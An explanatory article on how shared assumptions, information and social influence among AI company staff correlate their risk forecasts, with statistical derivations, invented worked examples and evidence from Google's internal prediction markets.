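# Shared culture and correlated errors in forecasts by AI company staff

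## Why companies ask their own staff, and what averaging their answers does

Companies that develop AI systems sometimes ask their own employees to forecast the risks of those systems. An employee might estimate the probability that a model will help someone carry out a serious cyberattack within a year, or that it could soon do a junior researcher's job. The company combines the answers and can use the result to help judge how dangerous the model is. In February 2026, Anthropic based its judgment that one of its models could not yet automate AI research mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an outside organization that tests AI systems.

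Suppose that forty employees of an AI company estimate the probability of a dangerous outcome, and nearly all of them put it below 5 percent. These employees are an insider crowd, meaning a group of forecasters who all work for the organization they make forecasts about. How much their agreement shows depends on how correlated their errors are. If each of them examined the matter separately, their agreement is strong evidence. But if they all started from the same assumption, or all read the same internal test report, the forty answers may hold little more information than three or four would.

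### Galton's ox

The usual argument for averaging many people's guesses starts with a contest at a livestock show in Plymouth, England. Visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the closest guesses won prizes. In *Vox Populi* (1907), the statistician Francis Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible entries and found that the median of the other 787 was 1,207 pounds, less than 1 percent above the reported weight of 1,198. Half of the guesses were more than roughly 3 percent away from that median.

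Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found copying errors that had slightly changed the result. The middle guess was 1,208 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean of all the guesses was also 1,197 pounds, because the guesses that were too high offset those that were too low.

Galton thought the conditions had helped, because the fee kept out jokers, the prizes rewarded care, and the guesses were "uninfluenced by oratory and the like". He also compared the average competitor to an average voter. Perry-Coste (1907) objected in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, suspecting that most entrants were butchers, farmers and other cattle men whose work included judging the meat on a living animal. If he was right, the Plymouth crowd was more like a company's staff than an electorate, since many of its members had learned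 the same skill in the same trades. Their common training did not pull the average away from the truth. But butchers learn the real weight of every animal they slaughter, which tends to correct shared mistakes over the years, while employees who forecast a catastrophe that has never happened get no such feedback.

One ox is also a very small sample. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) cites three other guessing experiments, in which the crowd's mean was off by 16.5 percent for the number of candies in a jar, 1.8 percent for the length of a paper strip and 28.4 percent for the number of pages in a book. In the candy and book experiments, a large part of the error remained after averaging.

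### What averaging removes and what it keeps

In an invented example, a company asks five employees how many security incidents it will record next quarter. The count turns out to be 20.

| Employee | Forecast | Total error | Shared error | Individual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 | −6 | −4 |
| B | 12 | −8 | −6 | −2 |
| C | 14 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| D | 16 | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| E | 18 | −2 | −6 | +4 |
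| Average | 14 | −6 | −6 | 0 |

The individual error is the part of a forecaster's error that colleagues do not share. Employee E is gloomier about the company's security than A is, or remembers a bad quarter better, and such differences cancel in the average. They cancel exactly here because the numbers are made up. Among five real people they would cancel roughly, and more closely as the group grew. The shared error is the part that all the forecasters have in common on a question, here an underestimate of 6. Averaging does not reduce it, however many employees the company asks.

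Before the quarter ends, the company has only the five forecasts. They would be the same if the true count were going to be 14, and their average would then be exactly right. The company can therefore learn about the employees' individual errors from how closely they agree, but not about the error they share.

A shared error can change direction from one question to the next, or it can stay in the same direction. Suppose the group's shared errors over four quarters are −6, +5, −4 and +5. The employees miss together each time, perhaps because they all rely on the same unreliable incident report, but the errors cancel out over the year. If the errors are instead −6, −5, −7 and −6, the group has a constant lean, which is a shared error in the same direction on question after question. Optimism about one's own company would produce this. Asking more questions does not remove a constant lean,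 but a company that keeps records of its past forecasts can estimate its size and subtract it.

That correction is harder to make when the forecast is a probability. If staff give an event a 3 percent chance and it does not happen, the outcome fits their forecast well, but it also fits a forecast of 30 percent, so a bias in forecasts of rare dangers can go unnoticed for a long time.

### How much independence a crowd needs

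Averaging forecasts can work even when the forecasters are not independent, although people often say it can't. Two forecasters are statistically independent when knowing the direction and size of one person's error gives no clue to the other's. Independence matters, but it is not enough to make averaging work.

The more correlated two employees' errors are, the less averaging their forecasts helps. Most real pairs of colleagues fall somewhere between having unrelated errors, where averaging brings its full benefit, and always making identical errors, where the second forecast adds nothing. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) analyzes crowds whose members' judgments are both biased and correlated. It defines a crowd as wise if an average or other weighted combination of its members' judgments comes closer to the truth than the judgment of a member picked at random. Crowds meet this definition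 under a wide range of conditions, including many in which errors are biased and correlated.

But someone deciding whether a model is safe cares how close a forecast is to the truth, and a crowd that outperforms its typical member may still be far off. In the table, the five employees missed by 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 incidents, or 6 on average, and the average of their forecasts also missed by 6. All five guessed too low, so no high guesses offset the low ones, and averaging did not reduce the typical size of the miss. The average still does somewhat better under squared error, a measure forecasters commonly use that counts large misses more heavily.

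A shared bias can make a crowd's average inaccurate even if its members never speak to each other. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, give the example of people guessing the number of candies in a jar. An experimenter mentions the number 400 in passing to one group and 800 to another, and the two groups' average guesses differ greatly. Given the number they heard, the members of each group may guess independently, but their guesses center on the wrong value. A large crowd's average is reliably accurate only if the guesses are also unbiased, meaning that they center on the true value.

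Professional forecasters do not reliably meet that condition. Reia and Fontanari examined almost 10,000 sets of forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's long-running survey of economists. The average forecast beat most of the economists in fewer than 70 percent of cases. When the researchers replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had no bias, the average beat most of them almost every time. The gap suggests that the real economists shared errors, as one would expect of people with similar training who read the same statistics.

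Reia and Fontanari's conclusion that the crowd's advantage does not deserve its reputation seems too harsh for anyone who has many questions to answer. In *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions on 50 topics to nearly 2,000 people online. On a single question, the crowd's answer was more accurate than about 65 percent of the individual answers. Over a topic of 20 questions, the crowd did better than about 85 percent of the individuals, because even the best of them sometimes failed badly and the crowd seldom did. An organizer rarely knows beforehand which employee will be right, so the average remains a sensible starting point. These results support averaging over picking one colleague, but they do not show that the colleagues as a group are close to the truth.

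### Markets and surveys

Companies collect staff forecasts in two main ways. One is an internal prediction market, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract might pay one dollar, or points toward a prize, if a product launches by June, and nothing otherwise. An employee who believes the chance is 30 percent expects to gain by buying the contract at 20 cents or selling it at 40. Such trades move the price until buyers and sellers balance, and the company can then read a price of 25 cents as a probability of about 25 percent. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) describes two ways to design contracts for forecasting quantities. Google had an expert divide the possible outcomes into five equally likely ranges, with a contract for each, while Ford used a single contract whose payout rose with the number of vehicles sold.

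Companies were asking their own staff for forecasts before today's AI companies existed. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Schwarz writes that the economist Robin Hanson built what was probably the first corporate prediction market in 1990, for 18 participants at a software startup. Schwarz, who built the second of Google's two internal markets, also reports that a member of Anthropic's technical staff announced an internal market there in 2024.

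The other form is a staff survey. Each employee answers a fixed set of questions, either with a percentage or by choosing from a list of options, and the organizer averages or counts the replies. A survey gives every respondent equal weight, whereas a confident trader in a market can place a larger bet. Traders also see the current price before they bet, which gives them a fair idea of what their colleagues think, while a survey organizer can keep the answers hidden until everyone has replied. Markets are limited in forecasting the gravest risks, because a contract needs an outcome that somebody can check and pay out on, and traders could not collect on a catastrophe that killed them. A survey can ask about such a catastrophe, but the answers will never be scored.

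Companies ask their own staff because staff know things outsiders do not. They work with unreleased models, see experiments fail, and know which safeguards people follow in practice. Much of the formal evidence is also internal. The Anthropic risk report that METR reviewed relied substantially on unpublished material, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's work.

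Such knowledge does not always reach the people in charge. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute part of the interest in internal markets to the hope of drawing out information that is stuck in a hierarchy, for instance because employees think managers punish people who bring bad news. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's top executives scrambled to respond to its success, but Schwarz recalls that most of the employees close to Google's own language models were much less surprised. A forecast that left out such employees would lose valuable information.

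### Three routes to a shared error

Colleagues can make the same error because they have the same information. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* notes that correlated errors often arise this way. If an AI company tests a model for dangerous abilities and the test misses one, every employee who relies on the test report will underestimate the danger, even if they reason carefully.

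Employees can also share a prior, a belief they hold before looking at the evidence on a particular question. Cowgill and Zitzewitz point out that people may choose an employer partly because they are optimistic about its future, and that belonging to an organization may itself encourage a favorable view of its prospects. A whole staff can therefore come to share a prior through selection, the sorting of people into and out of a company by what they already believe, or through socialization, the change in their beliefs once they work there.

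This starting point is not always optimistic. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI eliminates all humans within a decade above 10 percent, as Ghaffary reported in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies had signed a petition for a mechanism to slow development. People who sign petitions or speak in public may not be typical of their colleagues. Still, a company that attracts people worried about AI could lean toward alarm, and a company's staff could even be too optimistic about its own safeguards while too pessimistic about the industry.

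The remaining route is social influence, a change in a person's forecast caused by learning what others forecast. This can happen without a formal meeting. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2008), in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows*, found strong correlations in the trades of Google employees who sat within a few feet of one another. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Afterward, a colleague wrote in a company chat, "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. The remark could reflect influence among colleagues, but it is equally consistent with their having held the same view before they met.

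In practice the routes overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a newer source of shared error, in which many forecasters privately consult the same AI model. Employees who each asked their company's own model about a risk would rely on the same information and be subject to the same influence, even if none of them had spoken to a colleague.

People often propose anonymity as a way to make staff forecasts more trustworthy. An employee who fears for a promotion, or does not want to embarrass the team, may report a lower risk than they believe, and has less reason to do so if neither colleagues nor managers can trace the forecast to them. But an employee can also sincerely give a mistaken forecast, because of a flawed test report or a belief that led them to take the job. Separate evidence is needed to show whether anonymity helps with errors of that kind, and how much of the agreement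 among staff comes from fear rather than conviction.

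## Working out how much a shared error costs

How much a company gains by polling more of its own employees depends on two numbers. The first is the standard deviation of an employee's errors, σ, which measures how far those errors typically fall from their own average over many questions. Its square, σ², is the variance. The second is the error correlation, ρ, which measures how closely two employees' errors move together, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when they are identical. Both numbers measure errors around their average, so a constant lean has to be included in the calculation separately.

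### The variance of an average

Suppose that n employees forecast the same quantity, each with an error variance of σ², and that any two of them have an error correlation of ρ. Now add up their errors. Each employee contributes a variance of σ² to the sum, or nσ² in total. Each employee also has n − 1 colleagues, and every such pairing contributes a covariance (the correlation times the two standard deviations) of ρσ², or n(n − 1)ρσ² in total. The average is the sum divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n²:

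variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The first part, ρσ², is the variance of the shared error and does not depend on n. The second part is the variance of the individual error, (1 − ρ)σ², divided by n, the number of people. When ρ is 0, the formula reduces to σ²/n, the usual result for independent forecasters, and when ρ is 1, it equals σ² no matter how many people answer.

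Two engineers on the same team probably share more errors than an engineer and a lawyer do. Even when correlations differ between pairs, the formula holds exactly if everyone has the same error variance and ρ is the average correlation over all pairs.

### How many forecasters sixteen colleagues amount to

In an invented example, sixteen employees of an AI company forecast how its next model will score, from 0 to 100, on a test of dangerous skills. Their errors have a standard deviation of 20 points and a correlation of 0.3. If the errors were independent, the average of the sixteen forecasts would have a standard deviation of 20/√16, or 5 points. With the correlation, the average has a variance of 400 × (0.3 + 0.7/16) = 137.5 and a standard deviation of 11.7 points.

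To see how many independent forecasters would do equally well, call that number m, set σ²/m equal to the variance of the correlated average, and solve for m:

effective number of forecasters = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For the sixteen employees, the effective number is 16/5.5, or 2.9. As n grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 3.3 at a correlation of 0.3. A thousand such employees would count as 3.3, and their average would still have a standard deviation of 11 points.

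| Employees asked | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Ceiling (1/ρ) | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The result comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They compared consulting correlated experts with consulting independent ones, and found the upper bounds on precision "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, described the gain from one more correlated expert as "usually very little". In the example, adding a seventeenth employee would lower the standard deviation of the average from 11.73 to 11.68 points.

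Survey statisticians had reached the same expression while studying clustered samples. To save on travel, a survey organization often interviews several people in the same neighborhood, and neighbors tend to resemble one another. In 1965 the statistician Leslie Kish defined the design effect as the variance of an estimate from such a sample, divided by the variance from a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of n people this ratio is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the denominator of the fraction above. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1975) includes an example with clusters of 50 people and a correlation of 0.10. The design effect is then 5.9, so 50 interviews in one cluster give about as much information as 8.5 independent ones. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, later derived a version that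 also covers unequal weights, assuming equal variances and a common correlation within each cluster, much as the derivation above does.

When a survey has a large design effect, the organization running it can send interviewers to more neighborhoods. A company that asks only its own staff doesn't have that option, because its staff are a single cluster, and asking more of them soon stops improving the forecast.

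### How large the correlation might be

Kish and his coauthors worked with household surveys, where correlations within a cluster usually lie between 0 and 0.2. Correlations between experts can be much higher. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) collected correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 from medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 from economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 from sports forecasting. They also describe something like an insider crowd, made up of thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine who used the same five pieces of information to forecast how many pages the magazine would sell each year. The average correlation between pairs of them was 0.60.

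That 0.60 is the correlation between forecasts, but the formula requires the correlation between errors. Sales rise and fall from year to year, and two people who both follow those movements well will give similar forecasts even if their errors are unrelated. A company can measure the correlation between errors only on questions whose outcomes it knows.

Broomell and Budescu also modeled where the similarity comes from. In their model, each expert's forecast is a weighted average of several cues, such as test results, plus random noise. Forecasts are more alike when experts weight the cues similarly, and above all when the cues themselves are correlated. A company that polls people who trust different evidence may therefore get less variety than it hopes for. One employee may rely on automated tests of a model and another on reports from people who tried to misuse it. If both methods miss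 abilities that the model shows only after further training, the two employees will make the same error.

Random noise also lowers the correlation, but it makes the average less accurate. Suppose the sixteen employees become careless, so that the standard deviation of their errors rises from 20 to 30 points while the shared part stays the same. The correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.13, and the effective number of forecasters rises from 2.9 to 5.3, but the standard deviation of the average's error rises from 11.7 to 13 points. The effective number compares a crowd with independent forecasters of the same individual quality, so it can make a crowd of poor forecasters look better than it is.

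Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, give the same warning about reading a low correlation as a sign of diversity. They tested 15 language models on 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, grouping up to thirty copies of the same model into a team. Across the questions, the median error correlation between copies was about 0.91, so thirty copies counted as 1.1 independent forecasters. The typical error of a team of thirty was only 1.7 percent smaller than a single copy's. Sixteen colleagues differ from one another far more than copies of a model do, so these figures are an extreme case and not an estimate for a staff. But the error correlation between different models was still 0.59, even though the models came from several organizations.

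### Adding a constant lean

Now suppose that the sixteen employees also underestimate the dangerous-skills score by 10 points on average across questions. The expected squared error of their average is the square of this underestimate plus the variance of the average, or 100 + 137.5 = 237.5. The square root, 15.4 points, is the typical size of the miss. With a thousand employees it would be 14.8 points, and no larger crowd could get below that. Even if the employees' other errors were independent, so that a large enough crowd averaged them out, the average would still be 10 points too low.

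An organizer can improve the forecast more by correcting for the lean than by asking more employees. Asking 984 more employees reduces the typical miss from 15.4 to 14.8 points. Learning the size of the lean from past forecasts and subtracting it from the original sixteen employees' forecast reduces the miss to 11.7 points.

### The diversity prediction theorem

The formulas so far describe what to expect over many questions, but the diversity prediction theorem applies to a single question after the outcome is known. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, writes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Crowd error is the squared error of the average forecast, average error is the mean of the individual squared errors, and diversity is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average.

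The proof takes a few lines. Call one employee's forecast s, the average forecast c and the outcome θ. The employee's error splits into two pieces:

s − θ = (s − c) + (c − θ)

Squaring both sides gives

(s − θ)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Averaging over all the employees removes the middle term, because the differences s − c add up to zero. The average individual squared error therefore equals diversity plus the crowd's squared error, which is the theorem rearranged.

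The five employees from the earlier table forecast 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 security incidents, and 20 occurred. Their squared errors were 100, 64, 36, 16 and 4, with a mean of 44. The squared distances from their average forecast of 14 were 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16, with a mean of 8. The crowd's squared error was therefore 44 − 8 = 36, the square of its miss of 6.

The theorem is pure algebra, so it holds for any list of numbers, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the forecasts need not be independent. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) shows that the theorem holds for exactly one family of error measures, the Bregman divergences, which includes squared error but not absolute error.

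Under the theorem, a more diverse crowd would make smaller errors if the average individual error stayed the same, but that average can rise with diversity. If the five employees had forecast 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22 incidents, diversity would rise from 8 to 32 and the average individual squared error from 44 to 68, leaving the crowd's squared error at 36. As Reia and Fontanari stress, the theorem guarantees only that the crowd's squared error never exceeds the average individual squared error. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* reports no evidence of a meaningful correlation in practice between the diversity of a crowd's estimates and the crowd's error.

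The theorem also gives no reason to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. If the five employees met and all settled on 14, diversity would fall to zero and the crowd's squared error would remain 36. The average individual squared error would fall from 44 to 36, so the employees would be more accurate on average, but the company's forecast would not have improved. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) states that, in general, the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in the variance of opinions. Someone who evaluates a discussion by scoring each participant can therefore conclude that the group learned something when its members' opinions only converged.

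Fortuna and Bertalanič saw this happen in their language models. The copies answered alone in the first round, then read one another's answers and revised their own in two more rounds. By the end, the spread within a team had fallen by 93 percent, but the error the copies shared had hardly changed.

### Why the spread of answers understates the error

An organizer who has sixteen forecasts but doesn't know the outcome will often judge the precision of the average from the spread of the answers. The standard method is to compute the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number. This works for independent forecasters. When errors are correlated, the differences between answers leave out the shared part, so the expected variance among the answers is σ²(1 − ρ), not σ².

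The next table applies this to sixteen employees whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points. Only the correlation changes from row to row, and the errors have no constant bias.

| Error correlation | Visible spread of answers | Standard error from the spread | True standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 11.7 |
| 0.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 15.8 |
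| 0.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 |

The more error the employees share, the more closely they agree and the worse their average becomes. At a correlation of 0.3, the usual method already understates the uncertainty by a factor of almost three. By a common rule of thumb, the truth should lie within two standard errors of the average about 95 percent of the time. With the standard error understated this much, the truth will fall within that range only about half the time if the errors follow a bell curve, and less than 40 percent of the time once the 10-point lean is added.

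Sixteen well-informed people with small errors would also agree closely, so close agreement is not in itself a sign of error. An organizer cannot tell from the spread alone whether the forecasters are well informed or share an error.

### Yes-or-no judgments

A company may count votes instead of averaging numbers, for example when it asks its staff whether a safeguard is good enough for release. The classic result for this case is the jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than one voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

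If fifteen independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, the probability that at least eight are right, and so that the majority is right, is about 79 percent. With 101 voters it is about 98 percent. If each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of fifteen is right about 21 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 2 percent. So if a company's culture makes each employee more likely to be wrong than right about a safeguard, polling more of them makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

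A majority vote can be less accurate than a single employee even when employees are right more than half the time on average. Suppose fifteen employees make forecasts without influencing one another, and the company's tests have a blind spot that affects half the questions. Each employee is right 90 percent of the time on ordinary questions and 30 percent of the time on those in the blind spot, which averages to 60 percent. The majority will almost always be right on the ordinary questions, but only 5 percent of the time on the others. Overall, it will be right about 52 percent of the time, less often than an employee picked at random.

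Influence can do similar damage. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) models correlated votes by making one person an opinion leader whom the others tend to follow. In a simple version, each of fifteen people would be right 60 percent of the time alone, but the fourteen followers each have a 50 percent chance of copying the leader instead of deciding for themselves. The majority is then right about 61 percent of the time, about one percentage point more often than the leader alone. If each follower instead copies the leader less than one time in six, most followers will still tend to be right when the leader is wrong, so a large enough crowd will nearly always reach the right answer.

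Pivato (2017) proves a more general result of this kind in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*. A suitable voting rule leads a very large group to the correct answer despite considerable correlation, as long as the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. A group could meet that condition by adding people with new sources of information, but probably not by hiring more people who have the same training and read the same reports.

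Berger and colleagues also say that when nobody's track record is available, similarity to other people's decisions can stand in for accuracy, because accurate people tend to agree on the right answers. This seems to contradict the warnings above, but the method requires that individuals do better than chance. That condition is in doubt for insiders judging their own company's safeguards, and the method cannot settle the doubt because it assumes the condition holds.

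### When a dependent crowd still beats one person

A company that finds its staff's errors are correlated could ask its best forecaster instead of the whole group. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), who defined the wise crowd, also showed when that is the better choice.

By the diversity prediction theorem, if every member is equally likely to be chosen, a random member's expected squared error equals the average forecast's plus the diversity, which is the variance of the members' forecasts. Diversity is positive whenever the members disagree at all, so the average forecast then has the lower expected squared error, no matter how biased or correlated the members are.

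If a company has some ability to identify its better forecasters, relying on them can beat a simple average. But according to *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, the company could expect one person to beat the average only if it were almost certain to choose a highly skilled forecaster.

Suppose that one of the sixteen employees is much better than the rest, with errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points instead of 20, and that all the error correlations are still 0.3. The average of all sixteen forecasts has an expected squared error of 129, compared with 100 for the expert's forecast and 400 for anyone else's. A manager who tries to choose the expert, and gets one of the others when wrong, needs to be right more than 90 percent of the time to do better than the average.

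If everyone, including the expert, has the constant lean of 10 points, that 90 percent doesn't change, because the lean adds 100 to the expected squared error of the crowd and of every individual. This helps explain why crowds beat individuals so robustly even when they are biased. If only the expert is free of the lean, choosing correctly 71 percent of the time is enough, so it can be worth looking for an employee who does not share the company's outlook even when the search is unreliable.

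Davis-Stober and colleagues also prove that some way of weighting the members, fixed in advance, always beats choosing one of them. One such way is to weight each employee by the probability that the manager would choose them. A manager who would choose a certain employee with 70 percent probability would give that employee 70 percent of the weight, and can expect to do at least as well as by choosing one person.

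Their results also show that the best crowd is not one whose members judge independently, but one whose judgments differ systematically, as far as possible, so that one person's error offsets another's. This corresponds to a negative ρ in the variance formula. Averaging two forecasters with equal variances would cancel their errors completely if the correlation were −1, but would only halve the variance if they were independent. Colleagues who have absorbed the same assumptions are unlikely to offset each other's errors much, which is one reason to consider adding outsiders. Broomell and Budescu summarize a 1978 analysis in which Hogarth found that adding experts who lower the group's average correlation helps more than simply adding the individually most accurate ones.

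Variety within a team helps less when one member is clearly better than the others. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five language models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6 percent compared with teams made up of copies of one model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures in their main experiment significantly outperformed a team of copies of the best single model.

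## Finding a shared lean in a company's past forecasts

To measure an error that everyone shares, a company has to compare its old forecasts with what happened. It needs resolved questions, whose outcomes it knows, and each employee's answers to them, since an average hides the individual errors. It should include every resolved question it asked, because leaving out the embarrassing ones could hide the bias it is looking for.

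A higher number also has to mean the same kind of news, good or bad, on every question. Suppose half the questions ask whether an attack will succeed and half ask whether a safeguard will hold. Optimistic employees will answer too low on the first kind and too high on the second, and the errors will cancel, hiding their bias. The organizer can avoid this by converting the answers so that a higher number always means worse news.

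### Splitting each error into three parts

An employee's error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome. The organizer can write it as a sum:

error = constant lean + shared error on that question + individual error

The second term covers only what is left of the shared error after removing the lean.

In an invented example, four employees forecast how five models will score, from 0 to 100, on a test of dangerous skills. Employee A forecast 54 for the first model, which scored 70, so the error was −16. The table gives all twenty errors.

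| Question | A | B | C | D | Average error | Shared error without the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16 | −48 | −12 | −36 | −28 | −18 |
| 2 | −20 | +8 | +4 | +16 | +2 | +12 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 | −42 | −22 | −18 | −8 |
| 4 | −1 | −13 | +9 | +25 | +5 | +15 |
| 5 | −5 | +9 | −19 | −29 | −11 | −1 |
| Average | −8.4 | −10.4 | −12.0 | −9.2 | −10 | 0 |

The organizer estimates the constant lean as the average of all twenty errors, −10. On the first question, the four employees missed by −28 on average, so subtracting the lean leaves a shared error of −18. Employee A missed by −16, which is 12 above the group's average, so A's individual error was +12. The lean, the shared error and the individual error add up to A's total error: −10 − 18 + 12 = −16.

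The organizer can then estimate how large each kind of error usually is. The squares of the twenty individual errors add up to 4,200, and dividing by 15 gives a variance of 280. The divisor is 15 rather than 20 because the four individual errors on each question must add up to zero, so only three per question are free to vary.

The squares of the last column add up to 758, and dividing by 4 gives 189.5 as a first estimate of the shared variance. This is too high because the average of four people still contains a quarter of their individual variance, or 70. Subtracting that leaves 119.5, a standard deviation of about 11 points. The error correlation is the shared variance divided by the total variance, 119.5/(119.5 + 280), or 0.30. The company can use these numbers in the variance formula instead of guesses, but with only five questions, the estimate of the shared variance could easily be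 off by a factor of two.

### The surprise in a yes-or-no outcome

The same calculation can mislead badly when the questions have yes-or-no answers. Suppose each event has a 20 percent chance of happening, and each employee forecasts 20 percent, give or take an individual error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Everyone's forecast is about 80 points too low when an event happens and about 20 points too high when it doesn't. The errors move together because the same outcome surprised everyone. The variance is 1,600 for the outcome and 100 for the individual errors, so the correlation between employees' errors is 1,600/1,700, or 0.94, even though they share no bias.

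Numerical outcomes are somewhat unpredictable too, since nobody can foresee everything that affects a test score or a sales figure. But a single yes-or-no outcome can only be 0 or 100, far from almost any sensible forecast.

An organizer can check for a shared lean among staff by asking outsiders the same questions at the same time. Both groups are forecasting the same outcomes, so a surprising outcome can't explain a gap between their average forecasts. If staff give a danger a 10 percent chance and outsiders give it 20 percent on question after question, the groups lean differently, and the company can see this before any question resolves. It still needs the outcomes to learn which group is more accurate.

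Outsiders' forecasts also help estimate the correlation between staff errors. Suppose the variance of staff errors on yes-or-no questions is 2,000, with 1,600 from surprise, 120 from errors that only staff share, and 280 from individual errors. Two employees' errors then have a covariance of 1,720 and a raw correlation of 1,720/2,000, or 0.86. An employee's and an outsider's errors share only the surprise, so their covariance is 1,600. Subtracting this from 1,720 leaves the 120, and without the surprise the correlation between employees is 120/400, or 0.30. This works only for errors that the outsiders do not share. If both groups relied on the same flawed test report, the subtraction would remove that error along with the surprise.

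### How many questions it takes

The table's twenty forecasts provide only five observations for estimating the lean, one average per question. The standard error of the estimated lean is the square root of 189.5/5, or 6.2 points. The estimated lean of 10 points is therefore only 1.6 standard errors from zero, and bad luck on a few questions could have produced it.

If the company had asked a large staff, the individual errors would have averaged out and left only shared errors, with a standard deviation of 11 points. For a lean to be at least two standard errors from zero, the number of questions must be at least four times the variance divided by the square of the lean. For a 10-point lean, that is 4 × 121/100, or about 5 questions.

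Detecting the same lean takes many more questions if they are yes-or-no. An outcome with a 20 percent chance has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, so detecting a 10-point lean takes 4 × 1,600/100, or 64 questions. A company that asks its staff four such questions a quarter would need four years to ask that many.

Both figures are minimums. If the true lean is exactly 10 points, chance will push the estimate below the two-standard-error line about half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the lean, the company needs about twice as many questions, roughly 10 numerical ones or 125 yes-or-no ones. Five questions that all depend on one event, such as a product launch, provide less evidence than five independent questions.

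### Optimism in Google's markets

Google's first internal prediction market left a record long enough for this kind of analysis. Between April 2005 and September 2007, 1,463 employees made 70,706 trades in 270 markets, according to the January 2008 draft by Cowgill and colleagues. Each market offered two to five possible answers to a question. Traders bet play money, which gave them chances in a raffle for prizes worth $10,000 a quarter.

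In 157 of the markets, the researchers could rank the answers from worst to best for Google. Most of the rest concerned subjects such as gas prices or reviews of a *Star Wars* film. The researchers compared each contract's price with its payout, which is the same as comparing a forecast with an outcome. Contracts on good news for Google returned about 10 points less than neutral ones, so traders had overpaid for them.

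In markets with two answers, the gap was much wider. The outcome that was better for Google traded at an average of 46 but paid off only 20 percent of the time, a loss of 26 points. The worse outcome traded at 56 and paid off 79 percent of the time. The draft gives standard errors of 6 points in one place and 23 in another for estimates of this lean, so the precision of the result is unclear. Markets with five answers showed almost no optimism.

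All the trades in a market depend on one outcome, so tens of thousands of trades are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error. The two-answer result comes from 50 markets, fewer than the 64 questions needed to detect a 10-point lean, but a 26-point lean can be detected with fewer. The overall figure of 10 points gives a trade of one contract the same weight as a trade of a hundred. When the researchers weighted trades by size, the lean fell to about 4 points and was no longer clearly different from zero.

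The lean also depended on the subject. Prices were about 18 points too optimistic on company news, such as whether an office would open, and 21 points too optimistic on performance, such as whether a project would finish on time. Employees controlled these outcomes most directly. The lean on demand for Google's products was 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Traders were about 10 points too pessimistic on outside news that mattered to Google. A company that used its staff's lean on outside news to correct forecasts about its own projects would have adjusted them in the wrong direction.

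Google's share price more than tripled over the period, with most of the rise in 2005, when the traders' apparent optimism was greatest, so a run of unforeseeable disappointments probably doesn't explain their lean. The lean also moved with the share price from day to day. It was 4.4 points larger than usual the day after the shares rose 2 percent, a typical daily movement at the time, and the effect disappeared after another day. A passing mood explains this pattern better than good news that raised both the share price and the true chances of success, because the effect of such news on the forecasts should have lasted.

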